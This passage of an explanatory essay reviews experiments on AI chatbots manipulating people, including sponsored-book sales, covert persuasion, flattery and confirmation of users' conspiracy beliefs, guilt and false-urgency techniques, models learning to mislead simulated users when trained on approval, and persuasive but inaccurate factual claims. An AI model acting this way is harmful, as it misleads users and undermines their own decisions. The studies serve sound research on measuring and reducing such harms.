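The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans online and asked for their views on some of the same proposals before and after they chatted with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with a model instructed to act as a discussion partner and not to argue for a side. The rest, a control group, talked to a model about travel.

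About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the chat had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the chats too, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no evidence of this association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so it doesn't seem to come from using a chatbot or from answering the same questions twice. The six models had very similar effects.

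Unlike the chats, deliberation also brought people's answers closer together. The spread of answers (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the original polls. In the chats it rose by 0.11 for the political proposals and 0.10 for the others, although this rise wasn't clearly larger than the control group's (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this explanation.

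### What matching averages can hide

The polarization result suggests that the chats and the polls affected individuals differently, even where the averages moved in the same direction. This matters because the endorsement test applies to individuals.

Suppose 100 people all start at 5 on the scale for some proposal. After deliberating, half of them would settle at 7 and the other half at 4, so the average would rise to 5.5. A chatbot instead moves the people who would have settled at 7 to 4, and the others to 7. The average again matches the deliberative poll's, but the chatbot has moved everyone further from the view they would hold after deliberating.

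Such an exact swap is unlikely, and the association also held within groups of participants who shared a party or started with similar attitudes, which makes large hidden reversals less plausible. But nobody took part in both a poll and a chat, so we can't tell from the data whether the chat led any individual towards their considered view. The p-values also describe a tendency across many proposals, so on a single proposal the chats could have moved opinion the opposite way from the poll.

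The polls are also an imperfect standard. Somebody has to choose the briefing materials and the experts, and the results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. They also point out that a chatbot could move people in the opposite direction from a poll by giving them better information. For reasons like these, they don't recommend training models to match the polls, and suggest investigating each large difference individually.

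Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence against the worry that ordinary political conversations with these models systematically push the public away from its informed opinion. It is weaker evidence about manipulation in Tarsney's sense, because participants reported attitudes but made no choices.

### Choosing again after learning of the sponsorship

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some readers used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, but didn't tell most of the readers.

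After picking a book, each reader could keep it or take $1 instead. Before explaining the experiment, the researchers asked readers whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose between book and dollar again. The table's detection score is the share of the books each reader named that were sponsored, averaged across readers, with those who noticed no bias counted as zero.

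| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who picked one | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
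| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

The first column comes close to the AI Act's comparison with what people would otherwise have decided. Out of every 100 readers, 34 more picked a sponsored book with the chatbot that tried to persuade them than with the one that only listed those books first. The Act's ban would still not apply, because an unwanted e-book does not cause significant harm.

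The second choice looks like a version of the endorsement test, because readers decided again with more information. Between 30% and 39% of them kept their book the first time, with no clear difference between the groups. If 35% of a group keep their books and the figure falls by five points after disclosure, about one keeper in seven has changed their mind. The other six did not necessarily endorse their choice.

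But the second choice differs from the test in several ways. Readers learned which books were sponsored but nothing new about the books themselves. The alternative to the book was a dollar, whereas the test would compare the book with whatever the reader would have picked without the persuasion. Someone who would have preferred another novel might still think this one is worth more than $1. Roughly two-thirds of the readers had already taken the dollar, so they had no book to give up and couldn't show regret this way.

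This disclosure comes closer to testing process endorsement, since it tells people how the chatbot tried to influence them. But a reader could resent the sales pitch and still keep the book because she now wants to read it. The explanation may also have caused some of the regret, because it described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. Readers who had seen the warning and the labels already knew about the sponsorship, but they changed their minds just as often as the others.

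The random selection of sponsored books may be better evidence about endorsement than the second choice is. The book a reader would have picked on informed reflection had about a one in five chance of being sponsored, whichever book it was. So if 61 readers in 100 picked a sponsored book, and about 20 would have endorsed one, at least 41 picked a sponsored book when they would have endorsed an unsponsored one.

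That doesn't prove the chatbot manipulated all 41. Without the persuasion, some might have picked a book they would have ranked even lower. Others may have been almost indifferent between several novels, like Sugden's diner who is happy with either cake or fruit, so they had no considered choice to be led away from. The same experiment with insurance or a pension would be more informative, because people are more likely to have a settled preference once they know the facts. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of product, in a single session.

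The researchers also found that readers were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot made the others less appealing by adding caveats or describing them flatly. The chatbots praised the sponsored book in almost every conversation, so praise explained little of the difference between conversations. They rarely made plainly false claims. Their approach resembles Anna's truthful but one-sided case in SELECTION, except that Anna believes her conclusion, while the chatbots were promoting books that the researchers had drawn at random.

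### Regret and approval in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary conversations rather than an experiment, in which people know they are being studied. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that hides users' identities, to look for "situational disempowerment". A conversation disempowers a person to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, or her value judgments or actions less true to her own values.

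Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, against her own values. Or it could draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

This combines two of the approaches that philosophers keep apart. The part about beliefs sets an objective standard, which Tarsney rejects. The parts about values and actions are much closer to autonomy accounts, especially those that require a person's motives to be her own. None of the three parts depends on whether the assistant used tricks or pressure.

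Conversations rarely reveal a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had a Claude model rate this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, the assistant enthusiastically confirmed something the user already suspected, such as a conspiracy by relatives or the police. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would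 have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

A few conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Signs of distorted actions like these appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%. The true figures are probably higher, since many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

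Regret is useful but imperfect evidence about endorsement. Someone who sends a heartfelt letter and gets a cruel reply may wish she hadn't sent it, even if she would have endorsed sending it given all the information available at the time. The complaint "It wasn't me" is better evidence because it is about whose message it was, not how things turned out.

The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. They also gave higher than average ratings when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values.

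So users seem to rate a conversation poorly when they notice that it has led them astray, and well when they don't notice. A company that treated a thumbs up as endorsement would miss the cases where the influence had worked best. Training on those ratings might also make such cases more common, since Williams and colleagues' models learned to mislead simulated users when trained on their approval. Sharma and colleagues tested one model of the kind used in place of human ratings during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

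The ratings have limits. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. All the data come from Claude, and users of other assistants may behave differently.

Much of what the researchers found isn't manipulation on most accounts. Users who risked handing their moral judgments to Claude nearly always asked it to judge, with questions such as "am I wrong". An assistant that answers such questions confidently may give bad advice without hiding anything, pressuring anyone or using a method that the user would reject. Disempowerment is broader than manipulation, and we can't tell from measuring it how much of it manipulation causes.

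### Counting manipulative techniques

Definitions based on the means of influence are easier to test in one respect, because the evidence is in the transcript. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* gives definitions suited to such tests. It uses "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or behaviour that a person could in theory resist, and divides it into two kinds.

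An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
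- It does so in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

These conditions don't mention intention, and the word "likely" means that an attempt can count even if it fails. The long list of accompanying techniques includes flattery, false authority, threats, cherry-picking and choosing a reference point for its effect, so it covers conduct like Anna's in SELECTION and the surgeon's in SURGERY. A chatbot with an outdated price list might also count, since it misrepresents information and makes people's decisions worse. NAGGING fits less well, because a worn-out parent isn't obviously making a biased judgment or relying on a mental shortcut.

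Under these definitions, one conversation can also contain both kinds of influence. A fitness coach might give a client sound medical reasons to exercise and shame him about his body in the same session.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* built on this work with nine experiments involving 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two groups then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. For one group, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative techniques. For the other, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive people or invent anything. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

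The researchers measured harm from the process of influence separately from harm from its outcome. For the process, they had another language model check each reply in the policy discussions for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. For the outcome, they recorded whether people changed their minds and whether they acted accordingly, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

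The model used at least one of the techniques in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet in the same policy discussions, the instructions made no significant difference to how many minds it changed. With or without them, it changed more minds than the cards did.

Results on the other topics were mixed. With the investments, instructing the model to manipulate helped it strengthen views that people already leaned towards, but had no clear effect on whether it reversed their views or got them to invest money. With the supplements, only the model instructed to manipulate reversed more people's views than the cards did. The researchers didn't count techniques in either set of conversations.

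Particular techniques didn't reliably predict success either. In policy discussions, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it disparaged some group or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory and don't show that guilt puts people off, because the model may have tried guilt mainly on people its arguments had already failed to convince.

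By contrast, *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a very close link between manipulation and success, but with simulated users. It tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios each, with GPT-4o playing the user and a version of GPT-4o judging the conversations. The more manipulative the assistant was, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. That correlation was calculated from 65 averages of 200 conversations each, which smooths out most of the variation between conversations. A language model playing a user may also give in to guilt trips that would only irritate a person. The experiments with people are much better evidence for predicting whether manipulation works.

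The DeepMind results fit the view that an attempt to manipulate someone can fail. A chatbot that guilt-trips a user may have treated her badly even if she is unmoved, and researchers would detect this only by counting the manipulative techniques it used. A regulator who has to show an effect on people's decisions, as under the AI Act, can't rely on that count.

Neither measure matches a philosophical account exactly. A count of appeals to fear may include some honest warnings, which aren't manipulative on trickery accounts. The outcome measure records only movement towards the model's assigned goal, so someone persuaded by a good argument counts the same as someone who gave in to false urgency. This is why the researchers call it persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. The outcome measure also doesn't show whether people would endorse their new view or whether it was good for them.

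### More claims and less accuracy

Guilt and false urgency may not be a chatbot's most effective techniques. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed British politics with one of 19 language models. The models tried to persuade them on 707 issues in total, using one of eight strategies such as storytelling, moral appeals or presenting facts and evidence.

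Presenting facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift that GPT-4o produced in the first experiment remained.

The claims were often wrong, even though concentrating on facts and evidence sounds like rational persuasion. The researchers compared some of an AI model's accuracy ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, then used the model with web search to check 466,769 claims. It rated 81% as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, compared with 78% when it used the other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one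 from the previous August, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

The evidence suggests that false claims are not more persuasive, even though a liar can say whatever suits the argument. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that more false claims made a conversation more persuasive. It seems more likely that models make more errors when they try to produce more facts. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable, because one kind of additional training made some models more accurate without clearly changing how persuasive they were.

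A count of techniques like DeepMind's could miss the inaccurate claims in these conversations. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation when it focused on facts and evidence, and about ten of them would be inaccurate at the rate above. It could do this without appealing to guilt, fear or urgency. DeepMind started from a definition of manipulative output that covers misrepresenting information, but none of the eight techniques in its evaluation is simply getting the facts wrong.

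It is also doubtful that people could assess so many claims for themselves, as rational persuasion requires. The average conversation in these experiments lasted nine minutes, so 25 claims would mean about one every 22 seconds. Even if every claim were true, a listener might trust the quantity of evidence instead of judging it.

Under Tarsney's definitions, a false claim about hospital waiting times could deceive a listener and still move her opinion on health policy closer to the one she would endorse. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how accurate the claims were and how far opinions moved, but not what people would think after checking them. They also note that their participants were paid volunteers and that people might not choose to have such long political conversations with a chatbot in everyday life.

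### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies can show how often the definitions disagree, because none applied several of them to the same people. The UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, for instance, measured well-being but not endorsement. A study that compared the definitions directly would need to record at least five things about each participant:

- what she chose, and what similar people chose after an honest conversation or none at all
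- which option she would endorse for herself after seeing the relevant information and having time to think
- whether she accepts the way the chatbot influenced her, once she understands it
- which techniques and false claims the conversation contained, and what instructions the chatbot had
- how the choice turned out for her some months later

Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to one of two chatbots that help them choose home insurance. One gives honest information, and the other promotes a particular policy. A week later, everyone reads independent material about the policies and says which they would advise their earlier self to buy. In the honest group, 700 of the 1,000 people had bought the policy they now endorse. In the sales group, 550 of the 1,000 had. The sales chatbot therefore led about 150 more people than the honest one to buy a policy they don't endorse.

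Now suppose the researchers show the sales group how the chatbot influenced them, and 300 people object. Of these, 200 had bought the policy they endorse. If process endorsement is the right test, the chatbot manipulated these 200, but under Tarsney's test it probably didn't. Another 350 people bought a policy they don't endorse but don't object to how the chatbot influenced them. The chatbot may have manipulated some of them under Tarsney's test, but none under the process endorsement test.

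The researchers would have to check that the chatbot hadn't also changed the judgments they were using as a standard. If people in the sales group were still more likely to favour the chatbot's policy after a week of independent reading, the chatbot would have partly caused their endorsement. The researchers should also vary the order of the reading material to identify choices on which people have no stable judgment.

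An ordinary sales chatbot might produce few cases where the definitions conflict, because it would often use bad means to sell the wrong policy. The researchers could add one chatbot that flatters people into buying the policy that suits them, a milder version of Irving's guilt trip, and another that reasons openly and fairly from an outdated price list. They could then ask participants which chatbots had manipulated them. The answers would show which definition comes closest to what people mean when they complain of manipulation, though they wouldn't settle what manipulation is.

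Serious harm would be the hardest thing to study this way. Researchers can't ethically persuade people to buy insurance that would leave them ruined after a flood, so they would have to use small stakes or compensate anyone who chose badly. To study large losses, they would have to rely on records of real conversations, but those users weren't randomly assigned to chatbots, and few come back to report what happened.
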